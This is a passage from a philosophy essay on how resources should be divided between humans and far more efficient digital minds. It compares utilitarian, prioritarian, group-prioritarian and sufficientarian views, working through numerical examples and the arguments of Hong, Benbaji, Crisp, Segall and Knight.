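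That reply is harder to use here because none of the digital minds in the example is very alien. Each has a welfare level of 10, which a fortunate human might reach. The humans lose everything because the digital minds are numerous and each needs few resources. The doubts that many experts in the survey by Caviola and Saad had about colossal individual minds therefore do not affect the example.

Shulman and Bostrom replaced "utility monster" with "super-beneficiary" because they found the old term pejorative and potentially offensive. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay on the dangers of utilitarianism at AI companies, criticises the new name and quotes their claim that a world of super-beneficiaries would contain far more welfare. That claim follows from their assumptions, but Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend maximising total welfare, and they warn that a naive way of respecting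 such beings could be disastrous for humanity.

A utilitarian would give humans something if digital minds stopped gaining so much from additional resources. A digital mind near the limits of computing speed might gain less than a thousandth of a unit of welfare from another unit of resources, and that unit would then do more good if it went to a human. With only ten units each, the digital minds in the example are probably far from that point, and if they reached it, the society could make more of them instead.

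Maximising total welfare would threaten humanlike digital minds too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if, as minds get larger, welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to build them, the greatest total comes from vast numbers of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, from a few giant ones. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of roughly human scale were the most efficient. A society of humanlike digital minds that maximised total welfare would therefore have to hand its resources over to minds of a different size as soon as it could build them.

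Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. On many of these theories, giving away everything one owns is admirable but optional, and giving away other people's property is forbidden. This protects humans who own something. Nozick held a view of this kind and rejected redistributive taxation, so a human with no property and no useful work would have no more claim to support in his ideal state than in the utilitarian one.

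### Priority for the worse off

Parfit (1997) introduces prioritarianism with Thomas Nagel's example of a parent with two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The parent can move somewhere that would greatly benefit the healthy child or somewhere that would benefit the disabled child somewhat less. Nagel thought helping the disabled child was more urgent, although the benefit was smaller. A human among digital minds resembles the disabled child, since she is worse off and harder to help. How much smaller her benefit can be and still take priority depends on how steeply a benefit's weight falls as its recipient's welfare rises.

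With the square root as the weighting, a human gets about 0.01 units, only a little more than a utilitarian would give her. That seems surprising for a theory that favours the worse off, but a short calculation explains it. Economists often use a family of functions in which the value of a welfare level w is

w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or log w when γ = 1.

The number γ measures how strongly the function favours the worse off. At γ = 0 it gives simple utilitarianism, at γ = 1/2 it gives twice the square root (the doubling doesn't affect how it ranks outcomes), and as γ grows without limit it approaches maximin. *Eigenism* (2026), a proposal for an ethics that covers humans and AI systems, builds its prioritarian variant by modifying the same function.

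Let a being's conversion rate be e, so that r units of resources give it a welfare level of w = er. One more unit of resources adds e units of welfare, and at that level each unit of welfare has a value of (er)^(−γ). The value of one more unit of resources is therefore

e × (er)^(−γ) = e^(1−γ) × r^(−γ).

In the best division this value must be the same for everybody, since otherwise moving a unit from one being to another would be an improvement. It follows that each being's share is proportional to a power of its conversion rate:

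r ∝ e^((1−γ)/γ).

A high conversion rate has two effects. Each unit of resources produces more welfare, which strengthens a digital mind's claim, but the digital mind is also better off, which weakens it. When γ is below 1, the first effect is stronger, so the more efficient being gets more resources. At γ = 1 the effects cancel and everyone gets the same amount. Above 1 the second effect is stronger, and the rule begins to resemble equal welfare, which also tends to favour whoever needs more resources to reach the same level of welfare.

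| γ | Units per human | Units per digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (total welfare) | 0 | 10 |
| 1/2 (square root) | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 307 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 909 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 1,510 | 8.5 |
| No limit (maximin) | 5,000 | 5 |

A prioritarian can ensure that humans get enough if γ, the weight she gives to the worse off, is above roughly 3.14. According to *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020), one unit of welfare for the worse-off of two people is worth, at the margin, (ratio of their welfare levels)^γ units to the better-off one. If Alice has twice Bob's welfare, then at γ = 2 it is worth taking 4 units from her to give him 1, and at γ = 3.14 it is worth taking nearly 9, which plenty of people would accept.

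However, the value of γ that humans need depends on how many digital minds there are. Suppose there are 800,000 instead of 100,000. The society can still give everyone enough, because that takes 900,000 of its million units. But a prioritarian with γ = 3.14 would now give each human only 137 units and each digital mind 1.23. To bring the humans up to 1,000, she would need a γ of about 59. With that γ, it would be worth taking hundreds of quadrillions of units of welfare from Alice to give Bob 1. Nobody could arrive at such a figure by thinking about Alice and Bob, and a prioritarian who adjusted γ until the humans had enough would implicitly be using a threshold.

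One way to look for an independent reason to choose a particular γ is to ask how someone would divide the resources if she did not know who she was going to be. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a technical paper on planning, treats expected utility as a natural measure of fairness, and the mathematics is the same if γ stands for a person's aversion to risk. But someone with an equal chance of being anyone in the example has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of being human. If her aversion to risk was 2, she would accept that chance of ending up with 307 units, less than a third of what she would need as a human. People often accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits, so this approach tends to work against small minorities with needs that take many resources to meet.

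The value γ = 1 has a more formal defence. Maximising the sum of logarithms gives John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which follows from a set of axioms, including that the ranking of outcomes should not change if we measure each party's welfare on a different scale. We would then not need to know whether digital minds really need a thousand times fewer resources than humans to produce the same welfare. But in our example γ = 1 leaves the human with ten units, and *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* notes that the axiom arguably rules out the comparisons we need for judging fairness. Shulman and Bostrom have a similar worry about methods that give every agent's preferences an equal say, since a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a complex mind.

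### Replacing humans

The population has been fixed so far, but Frank Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, considers a society that can also choose who exists. He assumes that the resources that support one happy human could instead support ten digital minds, each with a hundred times the human's welfare. He states a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, which holds that a population becomes better if ten such minds replace one happy human.

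Imagine a universe whose resources support 100 humans, where replacing them one by one with digital minds makes things better each time. If "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the population with no humans is the best of the series. Hong takes it as given that this conclusion is wrong, so he has to reject the principle.

Most theories about which populations are better accept replacing humans with digital minds. If 100 humans each have a welfare level of 1, replacing one of them with ten digital minds at 100 each raises total welfare from 100 to 1,099 and the average from 1 to about 10. If we count the square root of each being's welfare instead, the replacement still removes a contribution of 1 and adds ten contributions of 10. Capping the value of welfare at the best human level would not change this result, because, as Hong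 points out, ten beings at the cap are still better than one.

His claim about prioritarians needs a small qualification. When γ is above 1, the function above gives every life a negative value, however good. A prioritarian who added up these values could reject a replacement, but only because she thought it bad to add anybody, including humans. If she added a constant so that a happy human life counted as good, she would again have to accept Beneficent Replacement. Hong makes a similar point about critical-level utilitarians, who think an additional life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some level. They could reject the replacements by setting that level far above the digital minds' welfare, but then they ought to favour extinction.

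Strong person-affecting views do better. They hold that one world is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for some person. According to Hong, a digital mind that would not otherwise exist is not better off for existing, so replacing a human with ten of them does not make the world better. But suppose Super Siri exists in world B and not in world A, and the two worlds are equally good. If we make Super Siri happier and change nothing else, the new world is better than B and so should be better than A, yet it is better for nobody who exists in A. Hong concludes that these views must treat worlds with different people as incomparable. Replacing humanity would then be neither better nor worse than keeping it.

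The earlier draft of the paper, signed FSH, listed sufficientarianism among the views that give no reason against replacement, but the published list leaves it out.

### Group prioritarianism

Hong's solution is to apply the prioritarian idea to groups, so that a gain in welfare counts for more when it goes to a group that has less. He supports this partly with an example that doesn't involve AI. Building a mall would give 1,000 humans one unit of welfare each per year but would destroy the habitat of 100 polar bears who would otherwise have five units each. The mall adds more welfare than it destroys, but many people would think it wrong to build it. They might say that biodiversity has a value of its own, but Hong thinks his view can explain the intuition with welfare alone.

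On Hong's view, the value of a population of digital minds and humans is g(D) + g(H), where D and H are the total welfare of the two groups and g is a function that rises ever more slowly, like the square root. He assumes that digital minds convert resources into welfare 1,000 times more efficiently than humans. With the square root, the best division then gives humans about 0.1% of all resources. If the advantage is 10,000-fold, humans get 0.01%, the same split that Shulman and Bostrom had suggested as an illustration. Hong finds the match striking, but it is weak evidence for either figure because it depends on his choice of both the square root and the number 10,000. With a logarithm instead, humans get half.

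Hong found these shares with a short computer program, but the earlier formula also gives them if we treat each group as one being. With γ = 1/2, a group's share is proportional to its conversion rate, so the humans get 1/1,001 of the total. With γ = 1, the shares are equal whatever the advantage.

Under group prioritarianism, the human share doesn't depend on the number of individuals in either group. If someone made a billion more digital minds with the same conversion rate, the new minds would have to live on the digital share. Likewise, the human share would not grow if humans had more children. This approach therefore deals with copying, the problem that made an individual prioritarian's γ rise so steeply.

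In the worked example, the square root gives the humans 999 units in total, or about 10 each, and the logarithm gives them 5,000 each. These happen to match the results for equal resources and equal welfare respectively, because there are a thousand times as many digital minds as humans and each needs a thousandth as much. Humans get enough if g has a γ of at least 0.76, a much weaker preference than the 3.14 an individual prioritarian would need. Whether a tiny share is enough depends on the total. Hong considers the resources of the whole universe, 0.1% of which could support an enormous number of people in comfort. A society with a million units that followed the same rule would leave its humans starving.

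### What counts as a group

Hong's theory depends on how individuals are grouped. If each individual is a separate group, his view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it becomes something like total utilitarianism. He suggests that groups matter when the features that define them help to explain large differences in welfare, as sex or race may do in an unequal society. Being human or digital would then qualify, unlike having a surname that begins with "k". He treats this as a rule of thumb. If humans lived among a great many AIs with only human levels of welfare, he would still count the humans as a distinct minority and give them priority for things like human schools and planets that humans can live on, much as a government might provide specially for speakers of a minority language.

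The reason for treating all digital minds as one group is less clear. Shulman and Bostrom expect some of them to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. With the logarithm, every group gets an equal share, so ten groups of digital minds would leave each human with about 909 units, and ninety-nine would leave each with 100. Copying digital minds within a group wouldn't reduce the humans' share, but adding groups would, so a designer who wanted more resources for digital minds could make them more diverse.

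Hong blocks part of this with the principle that populations containing different groups are incomparable, so nobody can make the world better by creating a new group. Without the principle, a society could seem to improve itself by slightly oppressing its bald members and so turning one group into two. But the principle also has the odd implication, which Hong admits, that creating a group by oppression does not make things worse. A weaker version would avoid this by treating the effect on groups as one consideration among several, but gains in total welfare could then outweigh the loss of humanity.

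The principle gives humans some protection once digital minds exist. The human group already exists, so a world where digital minds live alongside humans contains the same groups as a world where digital minds have wiped humans out. Hong can therefore compare the two and say the second is worse, but he cannot say whether it would have been better never to create digital minds.

An obvious way around this is to put each set of ten replacements in its own new group. Under the principle, Hong then can't call the replacement an improvement, but he can't call it a loss either. He answers that nobody could really do this, because it would require treating each new group in a completely different way socially. That is not very convincing, since his own rule of thumb identifies groups by what explains their welfare, and engineers could make minds whose welfare has different explanations without people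 treating them differently.

In FSH's draft, Hong was more pessimistic about finding a theory of groups, and doubted that any set of principles would be free of counterexamples. In both versions he says he does not need such a theory. He compares the problem to David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, on which the truth of a statement about what would have happened depends on how similar possible worlds are to ours. We judge that similarity partly by deciding which counterfactuals are true, and Hong thinks we should likewise decide which groups matter partly by asking which divisions of resources seem right. This is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it weakens the case for a human share. Someone who doubts that humans should get special protection will also doubt that humanity is a group of the relevant kind, and Hong has no independent argument that it is.

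He also considers the objection that, if a group's welfare includes the welfare of its past members, whether to give a chocolate bar to an Egyptian or to someone else could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Derek Parfit used a similar case against the view that we should maximise average welfare. Hong welcomes this dependence on history because it could explain why we owe reparations to groups that are no longer badly off. He does not discuss how it would affect digital minds. Humans have thousands of years of accumulated welfare and the first digital minds would have none, so on this version of the view digital minds might have the stronger claim until they caught up.

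The objection that worries Hong most involves a few fabulously wealthy royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If the masses are numerous enough, their total welfare exceeds the royals'. Group prioritarianism can then favour creating one more royal, with a merely acceptable life, over doubling the welfare of everyone in the masses. Hong suggests that a different way of adding up welfare within groups might avoid this result, but he is also willing to accept it, because he says we might otherwise have to give everything to insects.

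Humans can be in the royals' position. In the earlier society with 800,000 digital minds, the logarithm would give each human 5,000 units, five times what she needs, and each digital mind 0.625. All the digital minds would fall short, though the society could have given everyone enough. Hong's theory has no threshold for either group, and the feature that protects a small human population from being crowded out also allows that population to live in luxury at the expense of digital minds in need.

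## Whether bringing everyone to the threshold should come first

A threshold could rule out two bad results that other theories allow: humans starving among prosperous digital minds, and digital minds in need while humans live in luxury. But this works only if bringing everyone up to the threshold takes precedence over other uses of resources. Most arguments for sufficientarianism support only the positive thesis, that reaching the threshold is especially important. Protecting humans in a society with super-beneficiaries requires the much stronger claim that reaching it has something close to absolute priority.

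### The argument from need

Frankfurt's argument has roughly three steps:

1. A person has a strong claim to help because her condition is bad, for example because she is hungry or ill.
2. A person can have less than others without being in a bad condition.
3. So her claim depends on whether she has enough, and not on whether she has less than others.

The second premise is clearly true, though people sometimes forget it. Nagel once described Rawls's principle of favouring the worst off as a principle about the most urgent needs. In *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, Yitzhak Benbaji replies by quoting Frankfurt, who called it "a mere assumption" that the worst off have urgent needs. In a society of millionaires and billionaires, the millionaires are the worst off but may have no urgent needs.

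The premises do not establish the conclusion. Prioritarians also think a hungry person's claim rests on her own condition, but they think conditions get worse by degrees, with no special line between bad and acceptable ones. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* argues more generally that Frankfurt did not properly address critical problems in his original arguments.

Benbaji tries to show that there is such a line. He starts from another principle of Frankfurt's, that if Alice needs something Bob only wants, it is better, other things being equal, to give it to Alice. This can't be true of every need, since Bill Gates needs a private jet if he wants to fly around the world at a moment's notice, but nobody thinks this need is urgent. Benbaji argues that this is because Gates would not be badly off without the jet. A need matters morally when going without would make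 someone's life bad, so anyone who puts needs before wants already relies on a distinction between bad lives and good enough ones.

This is an argument to the best explanation, and prioritarians offer a different one. Meeting a need usually does a person more good than satisfying a want, and people with unmet needs are usually worse off. Benbaji thinks prioritarianism seems plausible partly because its defenders rely on our convictions about needs, but he accepts that his examples are inconclusive.

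One of those examples concerns two patients in severe pain. Alice has five years to live and Bob has three, and a scarce medicine could give either of them one pain-free year. Bob is worse off, since both lives are still worth living and his is shorter. Benbaji sees no reason to favor Bob, because Alice's pain is no easier to bear, though he expects many readers to disagree. If he is right, some differences in welfare don't matter even among people who are badly off. He still wants to distinguish a miserable life from a slightly bad one, so he sets several thresholds instead of one and gives a benefit more weight the more thresholds its recipient is below.

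Richard Arneson, a prioritarian, objects that welfare forms a smooth scale, so any line across it is arbitrary. Benbaji replies that we accept such lines elsewhere. On a popular view, a being is a person once its mental capacities pass some threshold, and killing it is then murder. Benbaji says nobody complains that a small increase in capacities makes too large a moral difference. But someone who agrees with Kagan that moral status comes in degrees would make that complaint.

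Benbaji's account also helps with expensive tastes. Dworkin's Louis cannot be content without luxuries, so he seems to fall below the threshold whenever he lacks them. Benbaji replies that someone like Louis usually needs either the luxuries or help in losing the desire for them. This would limit what a designer could achieve by building a digital mind that is miserable without enormous computing power. The mind might have a claim to relief from the desire rather than to the computing power, although altering a mind's desires raises its own moral questions.

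None of this supports absolute priority, which Benbaji rejects as clearly counterintuitive. His companion paper, *Sufficiency or Priority?*, says only that people below the threshold should have "at least some priority". The principle about needs and wants also applies only when other things are equal. A starving human's need for food comes before one digital mind's wish to run faster, but the principle does not settle whether it also comes before the same wish in a billion digital minds.

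### Crisp's compassionate spectator

Roger Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, defends absolute priority by asking what an impartial and compassionate spectator would care about. His best-known example is the Beverly Hills case. We can give fine wine to 10 rich people or to 10,000 super-rich people, and each recipient gains two units of welfare. A prioritarian who gives enough weight to the worse off would choose the 10 rich people. Crisp finds this absurd, and concludes that above a certain level, priority for the worse off disappears entirely. His argument runs as follows:

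1. The special concern we owe to people who are badly off is the concern that an impartial, compassionate spectator would feel for them.
2. Compassion responds to people's being badly off, so it stops at the level where a person has enough.
3. Benefits to people below that level therefore have a special priority, and benefits to people above it have none.
4. That priority is absolute.

The Beverly Hills case is meant to support the second step. Temkin's *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003) treats it as a threat to egalitarianism as well as to prioritarianism. According to Knight, Temkin answers that the case misleads us. The names make us think of money, and rich people probably gain no welfare from being richer still. They also remind us of our own world, where people who live in Beverly Hills already have far more than they deserve. Crisp replies in *Egalitarianism and Compassion* (2003) that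 the numbers represent well-being and that the case isolates the relevant factors from our messy world. That is a fair answer, but we then have to judge a world that is much harder to imagine.

A guarantee for humans depends on the first and fourth steps, not on the outcome of this dispute. Even if compassion extended slightly to the rich, a starving person's claim would be just as strong.

Benbaji doubts the first step, because the spectator must have reasons for his feelings. Some fact about the people at a given level must explain why compassion stops there and not higher, and the theory should then rest on that fact. Shlomi Segall, in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, adds that compassion is a feature of whoever gives the help. Suppose Smith is below the threshold until he strikes gold by luck. The outcome is better, though nobody has shown him compassion. Crisp told Temkin that he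 meant a modified compassion that tracks just claims, and Segall infers that the just claims must then be what matters. Crisp could accept this and use the spectator to find out who has such claims, but he would still need to explain what the claims rest on.

The fourth step is the least secure. Even if compassion stops at the threshold, it does not follow that compassion always outweighs every other concern. Crisp thinks that benefits above the threshold still matter according to their size and the number of people who receive them, so the spectator has something to weigh against compassion. He admits that his view prefers the smallest non-trivial benefit below the threshold to any benefit above it, however many people would receive it. He says this may be less implausible once we recognise that compassion no longer applies above the threshold, but this reply only repeats the second step.

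Crisp's objection to giving absolute priority to the single worst-off person makes this more awkward. That rule would require us to give her a chocolate rather than relieve the serious pain of a thousand others who are very slightly better off, which he calls almost as absurd as levelling down. His own view avoids that result because the thousand are also badly off and so also attract compassion. But if they were comfortably above the threshold and could each gain a wonderful life, he would have to disregard them.

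### Values that can be satisfied completely

Lasse Nielsen and Ben Davies argue that the conflict does not arise, because the values relevant to justice are satiable, which means that a person can have them completely. Autonomy might be an example. Money makes a poor person more autonomous, but only until she is fully able to run her own life. On their view, justice requires that everyone reach this point. Someone above it can become happier, but not in a way that matters to justice, so there is nothing above the threshold to weigh against a shortfall below it. Nielsen thinks that people who use examples in which one person has 99 units and another has 200 commit a "numbers fallacy", because they assume that the value in question can always increase.

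In the society of humans and digital minds, this argument would protect humans completely, because a digital mind with nine times as many resources as it needs would have no further claim of justice. But one weakness in this setting is that Nielsen describes the threshold as the point beyond which no *human* person can be relevantly better off. A mind that thinks thousands of times faster than we do might keep gaining autonomy or capabilities long after a human had stopped. If its values could be fully satisfied only with enormous resources, it would still be owed those resources as a matter of justice.

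The second weakness is that Davies distinguishes what justice demands from how good a distribution is overall. Gains to digital minds could then be very good even if they were irrelevant to justice. A society would have to decide whether justice always comes before other moral reasons, which is again the question of absolute priority.

Susumu Cato and Hun Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, examine whether satiable values can also answer the objection that sufficientarianism is discontinuous. A theory is continuous if a small change in the morally relevant facts never produces a sudden jump in its verdicts. Cato and Chung think continuity matters because we can't measure welfare precisely, and a small measurement error could change the verdict of a discontinuous theory. This concern is especially serious when we compare a human's welfare with a computer's.

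They show that satiability does not explain discontinuity. Suppose a person's autonomy increases with her resources r until she has t units, and then stops increasing. We can write this as

a(r) = r if r < t, and a(r) = t if r ≥ t.

The line becomes flat at t without a jump. If autonomy instead jumped by 100 when she received the last unit, it would still be satiable, but discontinuous. Satiability can therefore explain why gains above the threshold count for nothing, but not why the final step to the threshold should matter far more than the step before it.

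Davies also argued that sufficientarians could accept continuity if they considered every morally relevant factor, including autonomy, not only welfare. Cato and Chung prove that this does not help the headcount rule, because a theory that counts how many people reach a threshold of autonomy will jump at that threshold instead. They conclude that no sufficientarian can avoid discontinuity, but they do not prove this, since a rule that only minimises total shortfall is continuous. Their own formula for a non-headcount version of the view contains a bonus for reaching the threshold, and the jump disappears when the bonus is zero.

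Minimising shortfall alone gives no value to gains above the threshold, and counting them as a tiebreaker, as Zameska does, brings back the discontinuity. Suppose 100 units is enough, and a human has exactly 100 in each of two societies. The digital minds have 1,000 each in the first society and 500 each in the second, so the tiebreaker makes the first better. If the human in the first society has 99.999 instead, absolute priority makes the second better. Someone who wants absolute priority has to accept either that gains above the threshold are worthless or that an imperceptible difference in one person's welfare can outweigh large gains for everyone else.

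### Segall's search for a value behind the threshold

Segall argues that sufficientarianism has no foundation, at least as a view about which outcomes are better. He sets the threshold at a welfare level of 20 and begins by asking *for whom* it could be better to give priority to people below it.

Giving a benefit to someone below the threshold need not do them more good than it would do someone above it. A spoonful of caviar might give a homeless man as much welfare as it gives a rich connoisseur, and a sufficientarian would still want the homeless man to have it. Putting people below the threshold first is also not always better for other people or for society as a whole. If the threshold is 20, sufficientarians prefer a society with welfare levels of 21 and 22 to one with levels of 19 and 25, although the better-off person has less and the total is lower.

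Giving absolute priority to the threshold can also require a choice that is better for nobody. Bob, a patient, can have a treatment that is certain to leave him at a welfare level of 21, or one with equal chances of leaving him at 19 or 30. The second has the higher expected welfare, 24.5, so it is plausibly better for him unless he is very averse to risk. But a guardian who gave the threshold absolute priority would have to choose the first, even if nobody else was affected.

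Segall does not think this refutes sufficientarianism, because egalitarians and prioritarians also sometimes prefer outcomes that are better for nobody. But egalitarians can explain why those outcomes are better by appealing to the value of equality, and prioritarians by appealing to the greater value of benefits to people who are worse off. Segall considers several values sufficientarians could appeal to, including virtue, desert, autonomy and fairness, and finds none suitable. Fairness looks the most promising, but sufficientarians would have to explain why it should stop mattering at the threshold, which is what they were trying to explain.

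This is less damaging than it looks. The value that Segall allows prioritarians just restates prioritarianism, and he deliberately does not ask what lies behind it. Sufficientarians could likewise claim that it is bad for anyone to have a bad life. Benbaji compares the difference between bad and good lives to that between pain and pleasure, since pain is not merely a low level of pleasure. Someone convinced by this comparison has the value Segall was looking for, though someone who thinks that lives differ only by degree will see it as an invention to save the theory.

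Segall also does not challenge the view that a society *owes* each of its members enough, whether or not this produces the best outcome. A guarantee for humans is most naturally read as a claim about what society owes them. His objection is therefore a problem mainly for people who want to show that a world with the guarantee is better than one without it.

### Knight's charges of excess

Knight accepts, for the sake of argument, that there is a threshold and that it matters in itself. But he argues that absolute priority for people below it gives them more than justice allows. In his examples, a person with 100 units has enough.

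The first objection is that absolute priority ignores the size of benefits. Suppose the threshold is 100, and we can have Alice at 200 and Bob at 99, or both at 100. Absolute priority requires the second option, which leaves Alice 100 units worse off to make Bob one unit better off. The second option is also more equal, but sufficientarians cannot appeal to that while somebody is still below the threshold.

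Crisp could answer that only non-trivial benefits have absolute priority and that one unit is trivial. Knight replies that the difference between a trivial and a non-trivial benefit may itself be tiny, so the same problem arises at that boundary. He argues that using capabilities instead of welfare makes the problem worse, because each capability has its own threshold, and the smallest shortfall in any one of them could block an enormous benefit to someone else.

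The second objection is that absolute priority ignores how many people would lose out. If ten people could have 200 while Bob has 99, absolute priority still requires all eleven to have 100. Knight points out that this would be true even if there were billions of people instead of ten.

Many sufficientarians think the alternative is worse, because they share Zameska's worry about trivial benefits adding up. In T. M. Scanlon's example, a man is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Most people think we should rescue him. Knight responds with the example of an airport that could replace its shabby terminal. Ten million passengers a year would have shorter queues and nicer surroundings, but a handful of builders would probably be seriously injured. He thinks replacing the terminal is permissible,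 and that the transmitter case distorts our judgement because we can picture the victim but not the viewers.

Each builder at the airport faces a small risk, and nobody knows who will be hurt, whereas the man in the transmitter room is certain to suffer unless we help him. Knight's example therefore supports exposing people to small risks for the sake of many others more strongly than it supports leaving a particular human with less than enough.

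Risk creates a serious problem for absolute priority, though. Segall argues that sufficientarians can't restrict their view to outcomes that are certain, because anyone who cares so much about people being above the threshold must also care about their chances of being above it. There would always be another way to reduce the risk that some human falls short, such as safer buildings or better medicine. In the worked example, strict priority would require spending the whole surplus on such measures before any digital mind received more than it needed, so a guarantee of enough could become an almost unlimited claim.

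Knight's third charge concerns responsibility and desert. Half the people in a society, the saints, work hard for everyone's benefit, while the other half, the sinners, waste their talents or burn down their own houses. The saints deserve 200 units and the sinners deserve 90. Suppose the threshold is 100 units and there are two options. The first gives the saints 200 and the sinners 99, and the second gives the saints 100 and the sinners 200. Absolute priority favours the second, which gives the sinners twice as much as the saints to cover a shortfall of one unit.

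Casal suggested letting people's choices justify inequalities as long as nobody has less than enough, but this compromise leads to the same conclusion. The reverse compromise would guarantee enough only to people who fall short through bad luck. It would not help people who fall short through their own recklessness, which many philosophers find too harsh.

A guarantee for humans could meet the same difficulty. If one human gambled away her 1,000 units whenever she got them, replacing them would reduce the digital minds' welfare by 1,000 units each time. The surplus would cover 800 of her losses, and a strict rule would set no limit on replacing them. However, her case would be unusual, since most humans in the example would fall short because of needs they did not choose.

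### One human against a billion digital minds

To test the guarantee as hard as possible, suppose that 100 units is enough, a billion digital minds have 100 each, and one human has 99. The only available engineer can either repair the human's heating, which would bring her to 100, or write a program that would benefit every digital mind. The table shows how much each digital mind would have to gain before the program became the better choice, both in this case and if the human had 50 units and the repair would still bring her to 100.

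| Rule | Human at 99 | Human at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute priority | No gain is enough | No gain is enough |
| Absolute priority for non-trivial benefits, where one unit is trivial | Almost any gain | No gain is enough |
| Units below the threshold count 101 times as much | 0.0000001 | 0.000005 |
| Units below the threshold count a trillion times as much | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Units below count 101 times as much, but all gains above together never count for more than 50 | No gain is enough | No gain is enough |

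The engineer's time matters here because everyone can use a program once it exists. An ordinary resource such as a unit of energy can go to only one mind, so a billion digital minds get no more total welfare from it than one would. That is why giving every human enough took fairly few resources in the worked example, even though Knight's examples are alarming. For energy or money, the weight that humans need depends on the conversion rate, but for programs, discoveries and anything else that many minds can share, it also depends on how many digital minds there are.

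Under absolute priority, the human gets her heating however much the digital minds would gain from the alternative. A billion minds lose a possibly immense benefit for an improvement she might hardly notice. Huseby calls this the problem of waste and accepts it as a consequence of concern for the badly off. He points out that strict versions of rival theories are wasteful too, but this shows only that strict rules in general have the problem.

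Exempting trivial benefits removes the most implausible verdicts and still protects a human who is far below the threshold. But the rule has to measure how far she is below the threshold, not the size of each loss. Otherwise a society could take one unit from her a hundred times, call each loss trivial, and leave her with nothing. But then the exemption amounts to giving absolute priority to a slightly lower threshold, and the verdict changes just as suddenly there.

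A finite weight avoids these problems but doesn't guarantee that everyone will have enough. In Knight's case of Alice and Bob, a weight of 101 gives a score of 20,200 when both are at 100 and 20,199 when Alice is at 200 and Bob is at 99, so it is just enough to protect Bob. With a billion people in Alice's position, the weight would have to exceed 100 billion. A sufficientarian could choose a weight that large, but her only reason for it would be that it produces the result she wants, and a larger digital gain would still outweigh the human shortfall. Knight says absolute priority is appealing partly because it needs no such number.

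Cato and Chung recommend prospect utilitarianism, which Chung proposed in 2017, as a way to keep the attractions of sufficientarianism without the discontinuity. It adds up everyone's utility, but takes the shape of each person's utility curve from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses. According to Cato and Chung, the best distribution then always brings as many people as possible to the threshold. That result depends on the shape of the curves, and a digital mind whose welfare kept rising at a constant rate above the threshold would have a curve of a different shape. Adding up utilities would then favour the digital minds again.

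We could also compare the human's claim with each digital mind's claim separately, without adding up benefits to different individuals. Copying digital minds would then make no difference. But if one digital mind could gain 10,000 units from the engineer's program, its claim alone would be stronger than the human's claim to one unit, even with that unit weighted at 101. Refusing to aggregate protects humans from large numbers of digital minds, but not from a single super-beneficiary unless gains below the threshold also have absolute priority.

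The last row of the table protects humans with a finite weight by limiting the total value of all gains above the threshold. If that total can never exceed 50, no gain, however large, can justify leaving a human more than about half a unit short. Limiting how much each digital mind's gain counts would not work, because a billion limited gains still add up to more than one human's shortfall. Crisp's idea that the number of beneficiaries should matter less the better off they are could lead to a limit on the total, if the weights fell quickly enough. The drawback is that the value of helping one prosperous digital mind would depend on how many others there already were, and near the limit, improving a trillion lives would add almost no value.

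Knight himself thinks the most promising view treats sufficiency as one aim among several, none of which always comes first. On this view, a distribution is more just the more it provides people with enough, increases total advantage, helps the worse off and respects individual responsibility. This answers all of his objections, and it would also fit many people's ordinary judgements about money and health care among humans. But a large enough gain in total advantage would outweigh the human's claim to enough, and her own bad choices might too. People who accept this view and still want an unconditional guarantee for humans would have to base it on something other than distributive justice, such as a promise or a legal right.

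## Whether inequality above the threshold matters

In the worked example, bringing everyone up to the threshold takes 200,000 of the million units, leaving a surplus of 800,000. On the negative thesis, justice has no bearing on who gets that surplus. Deveaux (2017), in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms*, reports the objection in Casal's 2007 article that this position "fails to establish" its own conclusion. Frankfurt gives good reasons to care whether people have enough, but those reasons don't show that people who have enough can never complain of injustice. Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, says that the negative thesis faces decisive objections when applied to people of the same generation.

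Vandamme reports in *Why not More Equality?* that Liam Shields rejects the negative thesis partly because it gives no grounds for condemning policies that take more from the worse off than from the better off when both have enough. Suppose 15,000 dollars a year is enough, Alice earns 20,000 and Bob earns a million. Their town needs 5,000 dollars in taxes for a bridge. If it taxes Alice for the full amount, she still has enough, so the negative thesis gives no reason of justice to tax Bob instead.

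A sufficientarian has two easy replies. Bob would hardly notice the loss, so billing him does less harm, even if it is no more just. Billing Alice also leaves her with no margin above the threshold, which should worry a sufficientarian who cares about people's chances of staying above it. Kanschik defended sufficientarianism in a 2015 article against the charge that it is indifferent to progressive taxation.

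The reply about harm does not work in the society with digital minds. Suppose each human has 1,500 units of resources, each digital mind has 8.5, and the society needs 50,000 units for a dam. It can take 500 units from each of 100 humans, a third of their holdings, or half a unit from each of 100,000 digital minds, about 6% of theirs. Either way, each contributor loses 0.5 units of welfare and still has enough, but the total loss is 50 units of welfare for the humans and 50,000 for the digital minds. Efficiency therefore favours taking the resources from the humans, whose welfare level is 1.5, rather than from the digital minds, whose level is 8.5. Anyone who thinks this is unfair has to appeal to the fact that the humans are already worse off, and the negative thesis rules that out as a reason of justice.

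### Dividing the 800,000 units

Once every human has 1,000 units and every digital mind has one, the society could divide the remaining 800,000 in very different ways.

| Who gets the surplus | Extra units per human | Welfare per human | Welfare per digital mind | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever gains most from it | 0 | 1 | 9 | 900,100 |
| Everyone, in equal numbers of units | 8 | 1.01 | 8.99 | 899,302 |
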